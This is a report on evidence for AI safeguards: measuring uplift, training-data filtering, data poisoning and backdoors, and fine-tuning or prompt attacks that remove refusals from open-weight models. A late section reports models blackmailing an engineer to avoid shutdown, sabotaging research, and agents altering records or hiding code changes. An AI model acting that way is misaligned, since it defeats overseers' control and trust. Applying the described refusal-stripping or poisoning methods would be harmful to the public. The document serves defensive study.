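The trial also tested models that are now well out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. For a DNA assembly task, the original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as requesting the right materials. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The models had often given bad advice at a step that required no manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes,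 so a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift.

Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology problems as novices without it, and that the models alone often did better than novices using them. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. If the AI does best alone, people may get more dangerous help from the same model once they learn to use it better.

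### Isolating one control's effect

The Active Site trial tested models with their safety classifiers turned off, so it measured how much the models helped but provides little evidence of how much a control would reduce that help. To measure a control's effect, researchers would need three groups: one with the internet only, one with the unprotected model, and one with the protected model. The effect is the difference between the last two groups.

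If people do no better with the unprotected model than without it, the control has no uplift to remove. Even if they do better, the control's effect may be hard to detect when few people complete the task. Under the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 900 people in each group to detect a control that cut the completion rate from 5% to 2.5%.

A cheaper method is to remove the control and repeat the test. The app firm could send the same thousand questions through the app with its filter on and then off. If the underlying model already refuses most of the harmful ones, the filter will make little difference, even if it appears to block many questions. This method can mislead when two controls overlap, because removing either one alone may change nothing even though removing both would greatly increase harm.

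*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) shows that a filter can appear effective because of refusals that came from the model provider. Mahato tested biology assistants in which the provider could refuse a question before an added filter could act. The main measure was how much more often the system intervened on risky questions than on harmless questions about the same topics. Two of the six combinations of model and filter passed the test Mahato had set in advance, and both used Anthropic's Claude Opus. The provider's own refusals accounted for a gap of 55.3 percentage points. Adding the filter reduced the gap by 4.3 points in one combination and did not change it in the other.

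In an earlier part of the study, Claude Opus 4.8 also refused 33.1% of legitimate biology questions, and adjusting a later filter could not recover those answers. Mahato tried using AI judges to check whether the answers users received still contained harmful content, but none of the judges met the standard set beforehand. Mahato therefore does not claim that the controls reduced biological risk.

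Firms can also compare results before and after changing a control. When Amazon found radiological uplift in its unreleased model, it added training examples aimed at the problem and updated its content filter. Gupta and colleagues then repeated the evaluation, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is unusually direct evidence that safeguards can lower uplift. However, Amazon made both changes before testing again, so the result does not show how much either contributed. The plans in the evaluation also could not be carried out, so the experts could only estimate whether they would have worked.

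Before-and-after comparisons are harder to interpret once a product is in use. If the homework app gets a new filter in July, harmful incidents may fall in August because schools are closed. A new version of the model or a change in how people report problems could also change the numbers. The app firm would learn more by switching on the filter in a randomly chosen half of its schools and comparing the two halves over the same weeks. Some parents would reasonably object if their child's school didn't get the filter.

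Field comparisons may be impossible for the rarest and worst harms. If nobody used a chatbot to make a biological weapon in the year before a control was introduced, a count of zero in the year after can't show that the control worked. Measurements of uplift are then probably the strongest evidence available, but they don't show how many people would have tried.

### Displacement

Displacement is misuse that moves to another model or tool when a control blocks it, so that total harm does not fall. If the homework app turns away 1,000 people who want to make toxic gas, and 700 of them get the same instructions elsewhere, the filter has kept the instructions from at most 300 people. The firm's records would still show 1,000 blocked requests and no failures.

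Modified open-weight models are already the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual images of children, so a hosted image generator with a stricter filter may simply lose some users to a tool that has none. The alternatives are also improving. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones in early 2026. A control on a leading closed model may therefore make a difference for only months before people can download a model that gives similar help.

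Not everyone blocked by a control will switch to an alternative. The alternative may be worse or harder to set up, and some people will give up. Bengio and colleagues note that when hosting sites remove a dangerous open-weight model, determined users can still find copies, but many casual users face a significant barrier. Delay can also help if it gives hospitals or software companies time to prepare. But someone who moves from a monitored service to a model on their own computer becomes harder to catch.

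The same reasoning applies when a developer decides whether to publish a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues describe "marginal risk" as the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models and technologies. A developer can argue that its model adds little because similar ones are available, just as a firm can argue that its filter achieves little because users can go elsewhere. Either argument may be correct for one firm but harmful if every firm acts on it. Small additions to risk can accumulate over many releases, and a filter that only moves misuse to a competitor might prevent that misuse if the competitor had a filter too.

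A firm cannot measure displacement from its own logs, because they don't show whether the people it blocks go on to use another service. Researchers would need to combine records from several services or measure the harm directly, for instance by counting calls to poison centres. Even then, they would have to separate the effect of one filter from everything else that changed.

### The International AI Safety Report's verdict

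The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* calls the evidence on how well safeguards work across diverse real-world uses "limited". Its table lists 17 technical safeguards, grouped into ways to build safer models, ways to monitor and control them in use, and tools for tracking models and their output in the wider world. These nine are the most relevant to the three firms behind the homework app.

| Safeguard | Reported strength | Reported weakness |
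|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Can keep harmful abilities out of a model, including an open-weight one | Sorting errors, and difficulty at large scale |
| Learning from human feedback | Teaches helpful behaviour | Can make a model deceptive or flattering |
| Adversarial training, or practice against attacks | Helps a model resist misuse | Some attacks still succeed |
| Unlearning | Targets particular harmful abilities | May not last, and can damage other abilities |
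| Content filters | "Very effective" against accidents and misuse | Need extra computing power, and some attacks defeat them |
| Monitoring users | Lets a developer cut off malicious users | Misses some misuse, and can obstruct useful research |
| Human oversight | Essential in some safety-critical uses | People trust the system too readily and cannot always keep up |
| Sandboxing | Limits the damage an AI agent can do | Prevents some useful work |
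| Watermarks and metadata | Help people trace AI-made content | Some changes to the content remove or forge them |

None of the 17 entries includes a figure for harm prevented. Even where they praise content filters, the app firm can't work out from them how many pupils its own filter would protect.

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for the shortage. Developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards and monitoring, and policymakers have little access to information about what works. Companies along the chain share little information with one another. Researchers lack data on how people use models in practice, and they still struggle to test reliably whether the safeguards on open-weight models will withstand attacks. A technique that works well in one firm's product may do little in another's if that firm installs it badly or never adopts it. The November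 2025 update adds that the threat keeps changing as developers build models differently and attackers find new methods.

The pace of development makes strong evidence especially hard to get. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied a team of four for more than a year, according to a co-author's account published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch, and four new leading models came out during the trial.

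The METR account proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that developers apply to every model. If a trial showed more uplift than expected, a developer could tighten the safeguards on a model it still hosts, but not on an open-weight model.

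## Whether filtering training data keeps dangerous abilities out

Filtering the training data is the most direct way to try to keep a model from learning anything dangerous. If it fully succeeded, the case for early controls would be much stronger. A clever question could not get the recipe for a toxic gas out of a homework app, because the recipe would not be in the model. In published experiments, filtering has kept much specialised technical knowledge out of small models, with little harm to their other abilities. It works less well against offensive behaviour, and it cannot stop a model from using facts that someone supplies later.

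### From a keyword screen to a finished model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filtering pipeline in unusual detail. The team, from EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted language models that knew little of the biology behind biological weapons. Their main training set had more than 400 million documents, too many to check by hand, and running an AI model over every one would have wasted computing power. They first used a check that needed little computing power, then a more careful one on the documents it flagged.

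1. **Keyword screen.** The team used a language model to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on worrying topics, and kept 6,178 terms. A document with fewer than two of them went straight into the training data. About 92% of documents passed at this point.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, which the team had fine-tuned on almost 200,000 labelled documents, gave each remaining document a score for how likely it was to contain the unwanted knowledge.
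3. **Removal and replacement.** The pipeline dropped every document above a chosen score. The team made up the difference with other text, so that all its models trained on the same amount.
4. **Training.** The team trained new models from scratch on the filtered data.
5. **Testing.** It compared them with an otherwise identical model trained on everything, both on the dangerous subject and on general ability.

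Even the most demanding version of the filter added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

Developers can also rewrite a harmful document instead of dropping it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* uses training data in which a language model has rephrased harmful passages so that they keep the useful facts and explain the danger. The worst passages become examples of a request and a refusal.

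### Choosing the threshold

A filter removes documents that score above a chosen threshold, and lowering the threshold removes more dangerous text but also more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues chose a threshold of about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which removed about 5% of the documents in the final stage of training. When they tried 0.5, the filter removed only 2%.

Their filters removed a lot of harmless material. On one labelled test set, the keyword screen caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The classifier removed less harmless material, but the documents it removed still included an article about a basketball tournament cut short by Covid, a news story about oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering.

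Missed documents are harder to notice. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured the effect of missed documents by corrupting their own filter's labels. When the filter was already fairly accurate, even a small rise in its error rate made it much less effective.

One proposed way to cope with a poor classifier is to set a low threshold for removing text and train a bigger model. The filter then removes nearly all the dangerous text and most of the harmless text close to it, but a large enough model can learn the harmless subject from what is left. In experiments, this moved models towards knowing the harmless subject but not the dangerous one, though the most aggressive filters also made models somewhat worse at everything.

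How aggressively a developer should filter depends on how much useful ability the model would lose. Filtering out sexual images of children loses very little, but an equally aggressive filter for chemistry would leave a homework app unable to help with chemistry homework.

### What the filtered models knew

The *Deep Ignorance* models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To test them, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. They dropped 405 questions that three other language models could all answer correctly from the answer options alone. They also ran a second version of the test that did not show the options side by side and measured which answer the model gave the highest probability.

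| Training data | Biothreat questions, options shown | Biothreat questions, options hidden | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keyword screen only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keyword screen, with the classifier added in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on either biothreat test. When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. When the options were shown, filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps because some questions still gave away their answers. Filtering hardly changed general ability, measured as the average score on four tests of knowledge, reading and common sense.

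The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge, as an attacker with the weights might, by fine-tuning the filtered models for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers from the excluded field. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that relied on the best available post-training defences. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which is closer to what someone adapting a model for a harmless purpose would do, did not bring the knowledge back either.

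This is a good result for a safeguard on an open-weight model, but the attack still took little computing. Each run took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can manage a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably manage several thousand more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material. The harmless WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and producing truly dangerous ones would require rarer expertise. That would probably delay an amateur for longer than a well-funded group.

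Filtering failed when the prompt contained the missing facts. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant summary. The filtered models did well when given the summary, because they could use its information without having learned the subject in training. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, did prevent this. No combination of defences worked when the team both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts.

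How much this matters depends on where the facts come from. If the model finds them with an ordinary web search, the user could have found them too, so O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little. This argument is weaker if the model can explain a difficult paper to someone who could not have understood it alone. The homework app has a milder version of the problem, because a model that lacks a fact can still read it in a textbook that the app firm has connected.

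The team also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping this would make it harder to teach the models accurate biology later than filtering alone would. They found no convincing benefit, and the false documents raised the models' scores on some tests.

The lead author has since become more pessimistic about relying on filtering (*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*). O'Brien worries that companies treat it as a robust solution for open-weight models, and expects even aggressive filtering to stop working as models improve.

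### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter must keep or discard a whole document, even if only one paragraph is dangerous. Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead. Neither of their two methods trains the model to predict the filtered tokens. One leaves those tokens in the text, while the other replaces them with a placeholder.

The idea comes partly from an unexpected finding about GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The model learned some French from short French phrases scattered through English pages. If a model can learn from such fragments, a filter that removes whole documents has to discard many good pages to catch them all.

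Rathi and Radford could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to biology than document filtering. Their largest token-filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with roughly 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

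On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their free-form answers were often fluent nonsense, including the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Performance fell slightly in biology but not in subjects further from medicine. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models got bigger, which is encouraging for developers of much larger models.

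This is better evidence about filtering out medical knowledge than about filtering out weapons knowledge. Medicine is a large field with its own vocabulary, which the filter could use to identify medical text. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier looks for text about the forbidden subject, which is not quite the same as text that makes a model more capable in that subject. A passage on general laboratory technique might help a model with dangerous work without mentioning a pathogen.

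### Why offensive text is harder to filter out

In several studies, models trained without toxic text were easier to manipulate than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on knowledge but not on *propensities*, or tendencies to behave in some way. A fact about a virus is precise and appears in few documents, so a model trained without those documents will struggle to work it out. But any model that has learned ordinary English has learned the words for an insult, and if its training data contained little abusive text, it may be worse at recognising when a user asks for abuse.

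Researchers compared two chat models of 1.7 billion parameters that another group had built, one of them trained on data with toxic and harmful text filtered out. The filtered model was only slightly harder to corrupt by fine-tuning, and it was much more vulnerable to one kind of manipulative prompt. The researchers caution against assuming that large models behave the same way as these small ones.

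*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* supports the same conclusion. It compares 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 600 billion tokens. Some were trained on the rewritten passages and example refusals from the start, some only after 20% or 60% of training, and some on safe text alone throughout. With the standard way of generating answers, the models trained on safe text alone were the least safe at the end of pretraining. After further fine-tuning on school mathematics, the models that had received the passages and refusals from the 20% point were the safest.

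The models that started earlier also saw more of the safety material, so the study does not fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. According to the paper, though, more material did not consistently make a model safer. For a developer concerned about a model's behaviour, teaching the model about harmful text can work better than filtering that text out.

Rathi and Radford found that removing knowledge can make refusals easier to train. They taught their models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model trained with medical tokens hidden refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. Rathi and Radford think that such a model only has to tell unfamiliar text from familiar text. That would not work for insults, since all the words in them are familiar. On the same test, the model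 trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Filtering makes finer control harder. Filtered models were poor at distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so a developer could not easily make such a model answer questions about neurology but refuse those about infectious disease.

### Image generators

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on collections with different shares of unsafe images, such as violent, sexual or hateful ones. An automated classifier labeled 1.2% of their original collection of nearly 8 million images as unsafe. They removed these images to make a clean version and duplicated them to make versions with higher unsafe shares. They then gave each model 9,000 prompts meant to produce unsafe images and 1,000 harmless prompts.

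| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe output on adversarial prompts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% (original collection) | 22.8% |
| 5% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 29.2% |

The paper emphasises the fall in unsafe output from 28.2% to 18.3%, but this compares the clean collection with one that the researchers had made dirtier than the original. A developer who cleaned the original collection would cut unsafe output from 22.8% to 18.3%, about a fifth. Filtering did not measurably reduce image quality, so even this smaller gain is worth having. On harmless prompts, every model produced unsafe images about 1% of the time.

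More troubling, the clean model still produced many unsafe images. The researchers suspected that their filter had missed some, so they removed every image that any of four classifiers had flagged. This lowered the unsafe rate across all 10,000 prompts only from 16.6% to 13.6%. They conclude that the model can probably assemble unsafe images from safe parts, for example by depicting a stabbing after seeing only harmless images of knives and people.

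Categories of harm differed much as they do in text. The amount of nudity and sexual content in the images tracked the amount in the training data, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship to it. A model has to learn what a naked body looks like, but whether a picture humiliates someone depends more on how it combines ordinary things.

Later training also undid some of the benefit. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the clean model on attractive images that all four classifiers had rated safe, and its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The model was still safer than those trained on dirtier collections, but by a smaller margin. The rate may have risen because fine-tuning made the model better at producing realistic pictures of every kind.

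The study could not legally include images of child sexual abuse. The best-known case of such images in training data involves LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion captioned web images. Developers used it to train early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child abuse. LAION, the German nonprofit behind the list, withdrew it and published a cleaned version the following year.

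Outsiders could find the images only because the list was public. By the time they did, models trained on it had been circulating for more than a year, and nobody could recall the copies. Similar material in a company's private collection might never be found.

Stable Diffusion also shows that people can keep using an older open model after its developer filters a new version. For version 2, released in November 2022, Stability AI removed adult images from the training data much more strictly than before. Many users disliked the result, and version 2.1 followed within weeks with a looser filter. A year later, Thiel's report still described version 1.5 as the most popular model for generating explicit images. This looks like displacement, though popularity alone cannot show how much abuse the stricter filter prevented.

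### Dual-use knowledge and larger models

The medical experiment shows both the power of filtering and its main drawback, which is that it removes useful knowledge too. A model that describes bone cysts as bacteria would be useless to hospitals, and vaccine researchers need data on pathogens. Rathi and Radford call filtering a "blunt instrument" because it removes a whole area of knowledge from the model.

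They propose that a company which keeps its weights private could offer the public a filtered model and give vetted users a complete one. The developer can make the complete model at reasonable cost by teaching the filtered one the missing subject, instead of training a second model from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler method, in which trusted users connect the filtered model to a database of the missing facts. The model's ability to use facts in the prompt becomes an advantage here. Neither proposal helps with open-weight models, because their developers cannot choose who uses them.

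Anthropic, describing its early research on an off switch for dual-use abilities, warns that some of these abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither filtering nor its own method could remove them cleanly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) asks whether dangerous abilities can also emerge from data that a filter has correctly judged harmless. They appear to do so in image generators. The question remains open for language models, which the paper notes are surprisingly good at inferring general knowledge from scattered pieces of information.

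None of these experiments used a model anywhere near the size of a leading commercial one. The closest thing to evidence from a leading company is an Anthropic experiment, reported in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The team removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data and trained new models on the rest. This reduced the models' above-chance accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by a third and preserved their useful abilities. The effect is smaller than in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two teams used different tests.

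It is unclear whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models get larger. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, its effect grew steadily with model size, but they warn that the trend might reverse. A much more capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that slip through, or from a handful of examples in a prompt. They argue that filtering would still be useful then, because a model that has to work out an unfamiliar subject step by step writes down a lot of reasoning, which gives other safeguards more chances to detect what it is doing.

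Classifiers may also become less accurate as training sets become more varied. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only on English, which they suspect explains some of its mistakes on translation exercises. A leading model learns from many languages, and often from images and sound as well. Classifiers also need to improve as models do. Rathi and Radford labelled their data with models far more capable than the ones they were training, but the developer of the world's most capable model has no better model to use for labelling.

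Companies say little about how they filter training data. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of *Deep Ignorance*, calls the large companies "incredibly secretive" about their training data. OpenAI has said that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for its 2025 open-weight model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of a model released this autumn removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information, but left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training runs. A company's statement that it filters its data can therefore mean very different things, and an adapter who relies on it should ask what the filter was designed to remove.

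### Poisoned data

A filter can also miss text that an attacker has planted. In data poisoning, the attacker publishes documents written to give a model a hidden flaw, hoping that a developer will collect them for training. A common goal is a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this on models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest training set had more than 40 times as much text as the smallest. Developers therefore cannot rely on the volume of training data to prevent poisoning.

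This seems to conflict with *No Safe Dose*, which found that the share of unsafe images mattered, not their number. The results probably differ because the model is learning different things. Millions of safe images also shape how the model draws people in general, so the effect of unsafe images depends on their share. A rare trigger appears almost nowhere else in the data, so few other examples teach the model a different response to it.

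Filters for dangerous knowledge offer little protection against data poisoning, because a poisoned document need not mention anything dangerous. Even if a filter caught 98% of poisoned documents, an attacker could still succeed by planting about 12,500 of them instead of 250. However, the main backdoor in the study only made the model produce gibberish. A subtler one might require more documents or might not survive safety training.

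Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data. People who adapt a model use far less data than its developers and can check a larger share of it by hand, so the teaching-software firm has good reason to find out who wrote its worked exercises.

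## Whether trained-in safeguards survive fine-tuning and open release

Training the model on the worked exercises may make it more willing to tell a pupil how to make toxic gas, even if nobody has tampered with them. During post-training, the developer taught the model to refuse such requests, but the teaching-software firm's fine-tuning changes the same weights. Refusal training often works well against people who simply ask for something harmful, but in published tests it has rarely stopped anyone who could fine-tune the model, which includes everyone who downloads an open-weight one.

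### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually start by training the model to imitate demonstrations, which are good answers to many requests, written by people or other models, and include refusals of harmful requests. Next, human raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the developer uses thousands of these choices to train a second model to predict what a rater would prefer. The language model then generates answers to many requests, and training adjusts its weights to make answers that the second model scores highly more likely.

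Some developers also write down the principles they want a model to follow, as Anthropic does in its constitution for the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one way of using the constitution, in which Claude drafts an answer to a difficult question, compares the draft with the relevant part of the document and rewrites it. The rewritten answers become training data. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that get past the refusals, and the developer trains the model to refuse those too.

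All these methods teach a model how to respond but leave most of its knowledge in place. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) explain in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* that this kind of training can make a model answer harmful questions of any sort, including requests for weapons instructions, even when the examples are harmless. Ten harmless conversations can't teach a model how to make weapons, so it must have had the knowledge already.

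Refusal may also depend on a small part of a model's internal machinery. Andrew Arditi and colleagues discovered such a part in 2024, and models became much more willing to answer requests without it, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

### Unlearning and tamper resistance

Unlearning is an attempt to remove unwanted knowledge from a model. In a simple version, the developer trains the model to get worse at predicting text about the unwanted subject, while training it normally on other text to preserve the rest of its knowledge. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, attackers have consistently undone even the best unlearning and safety fine-tuning within dozens of training steps, each a small adjustment of the model's weights.

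Researchers have therefore tried to make models resist later training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes two such methods. The first, TAR, trains the model against simulated attacks. In each round, it fine-tunes the model on harmful answers for a few simulated steps, measures how harmful the result is, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would produce a less harmful model. It also penalises the model for getting worse at harmless tasks, and the developer chooses how much that penalty counts.

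The second method, SEAM, is meant to make an attack ruin the model. Each training example pushes the model's weights in some direction. SEAM trains the model to make the direction that improves harmful answers as close to opposite as possible to the one that improves ordinary answers. Fine-tuning the model to give harmful answers should then make it worse at everything else.

Both methods assume that an attacker will fine-tune the model. Kuo and colleagues bypassed them without fine-tuning, raising the attack success rate from below 10% in most cases to between 16% and 96%. TAR generally resisted these attacks better than SEAM. Kuo and colleagues also proposed additional training that lowered the success rates by 10% to 20%.

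Researchers test how durable a safeguard is by fine-tuning the protected model on harmful material and counting the steps until harmful answers return. They need to repeat the test with many settings, because a safeguard that withstands one version of an attack may fail against another. They also need to check that the model still works, because a damaged model that complies with harmful requests would not be very good at carrying them out. When Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, made one model as harmful as possible by their measure, its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%.

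*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that inventors of these defences often describe resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best defence in tests by other researchers lasted several hundred fine-tuning steps. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The paper identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had published results from such fine-tuning before release.

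In the broadest comparison, Hossain and colleagues tampered with 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defences. They used nine kinds of tampering on each model and tried 40 settings for each kind. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its general test score. For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74.

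The defences either helped little or did a lot of damage to the model's general performance. The TAR version of one Llama model scored 0.12 lower under the worst attack, but its general test score was about 18% even before any attack, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Part of that drop came from answering in the wrong format. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) names TAR and one other method as the only published defences that offer some resistance and have public models to test. It adds that the papers on newer methods all show that harmful fine-tuning defeats those methods.

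All 21 models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. In a separate preliminary test, two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, were about as easy to corrupt, and 64 harmful examples were enough.

Defences did better against a much weaker attack, in which only 2% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and training stopped after 64 steps. One defence, Booster, cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the team had tuned it for that attack, but it reduced a Llama model's score only from 0.56 to 0.41. This level of protection might help a firm that has let a few bad examples into its data by mistake, but it would be useless against someone determined to remove a model's refusals.

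### Harmless data and insecure code

The teaching-software firm can weaken the refusals without meaning to. Also in 2023, other researchers showed that fine-tuning on as few as 15 harmful examples, or 100 harmless ones, could remove core safeguards from GPT-4. According to *SafeTuneBed* (2025), commercial services are vulnerable because the developer carries out the expensive training from human feedback once, before the customer's fine-tuning, and then assumes that the refusals will survive. The customer's data may contain nothing that reinforces the refusals.

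In tests by Hossain and colleagues, one ordinary Llama model reached an average harmfulness score of 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious attacks. The first figure probably overstates the danger to a typical firm, because the researchers searched for the settings that made the model most harmful, while a firm would choose settings that made it good at marking homework. But the firm can't tell how much its own fine-tuning has weakened the model's refusals without testing them again.

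In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to about a fifth of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code. The original model gave almost no such answers.

The effect depended heavily on the code's stated purpose. Egler and colleagues counted a similar set of insecure code among their harmless examples because its purpose was educational and training on it did not spread bad behaviour. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would slip flaws into a user's program, as well as how to write them. A filter that judged only the code would treat the two sets alike.

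### Current open-weight models

Tests on more recent models suggest that removing refusals is still cheap. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes an April 2026 evaluation of Kimi K2.5, then the strongest open-weight language model. Researchers spent less than $500 on computing to cut the model's refusals on a standard list of harmful requests from 100% to 5%.

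Stokel-Walker reports that in September Anthropic examined GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. With its safety restrictions removed, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. In separate tests, it wrote working attacks on known web browser flaws in 12% of attempts. Its refusals had therefore been blocking an ability that criminals would value.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for weaknesses, defeated the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro without changing any weights. The testers used DeepSeek's own API to send the model requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, but when the testers used three kinds of manipulative prompt, they succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every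 field. Each kind took 15 to 150 minutes of work, and the model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and programming.

This test used prompts, so it doesn't show how V4-Pro would respond to fine-tuning, but an attacker would have little reason to bother with fine-tuning. Somebody had already posted the fastest of the three attacks on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. DeepSeek could have trained the new model to resist it before publishing the weights. It can still block the attack on its own service, but not on copies that others have downloaded.

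### Training that carries over

Anthropic has had more success in getting good behaviour to spread from one situation to another. In 2025 it reported that, in fictional dilemmas, models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues trace the problem in Claude 4 largely to a gap in its safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat, while the test required the model to act on its own using software tools.

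Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, with the model behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model also explaining its ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
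| A larger set of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% or less |

Examples of good behaviour helped much less than examples that included the reasons for it. In the advice conversations, the user has the dilemma and the model only talks about it, which is quite unlike the tests. Training on these conversations still changed what the model did when it had to act, and gave the best overall result on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. When the team left out the step in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit the constitution, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

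Training on close copies of the tests did not carry over in the same way. It lowered the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had received this kind of training, almost never used blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who trains on the test can therefore get a reassuring score from a model whose behaviour has otherwise changed little.

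In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that training on documents about a model's principles also affects what the model learns afterwards. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values if they had first been trained on documents about different principles.

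These improvements lasted through further reinforcement learning at Anthropic. But that training aimed to make the model harmless, so it was a much weaker test than fine-tuning by a customer, let alone an attacker. Kutasov and colleagues tested neither kind of fine-tuning. They also warn that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test. Anthropic has since found worrying behaviour in new simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records or hid changes to code.

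### Controls on a paid fine-tuning service

A developer can sell fine-tuning without handing over the weights. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a separate version of the model on them, and the customer uses the result through an API. The developer can inspect the examples first, test the model before the customer gets it, and keep filtering its answers afterwards. It can also add safety examples to the customer's data so that the training continues to reinforce refusals.

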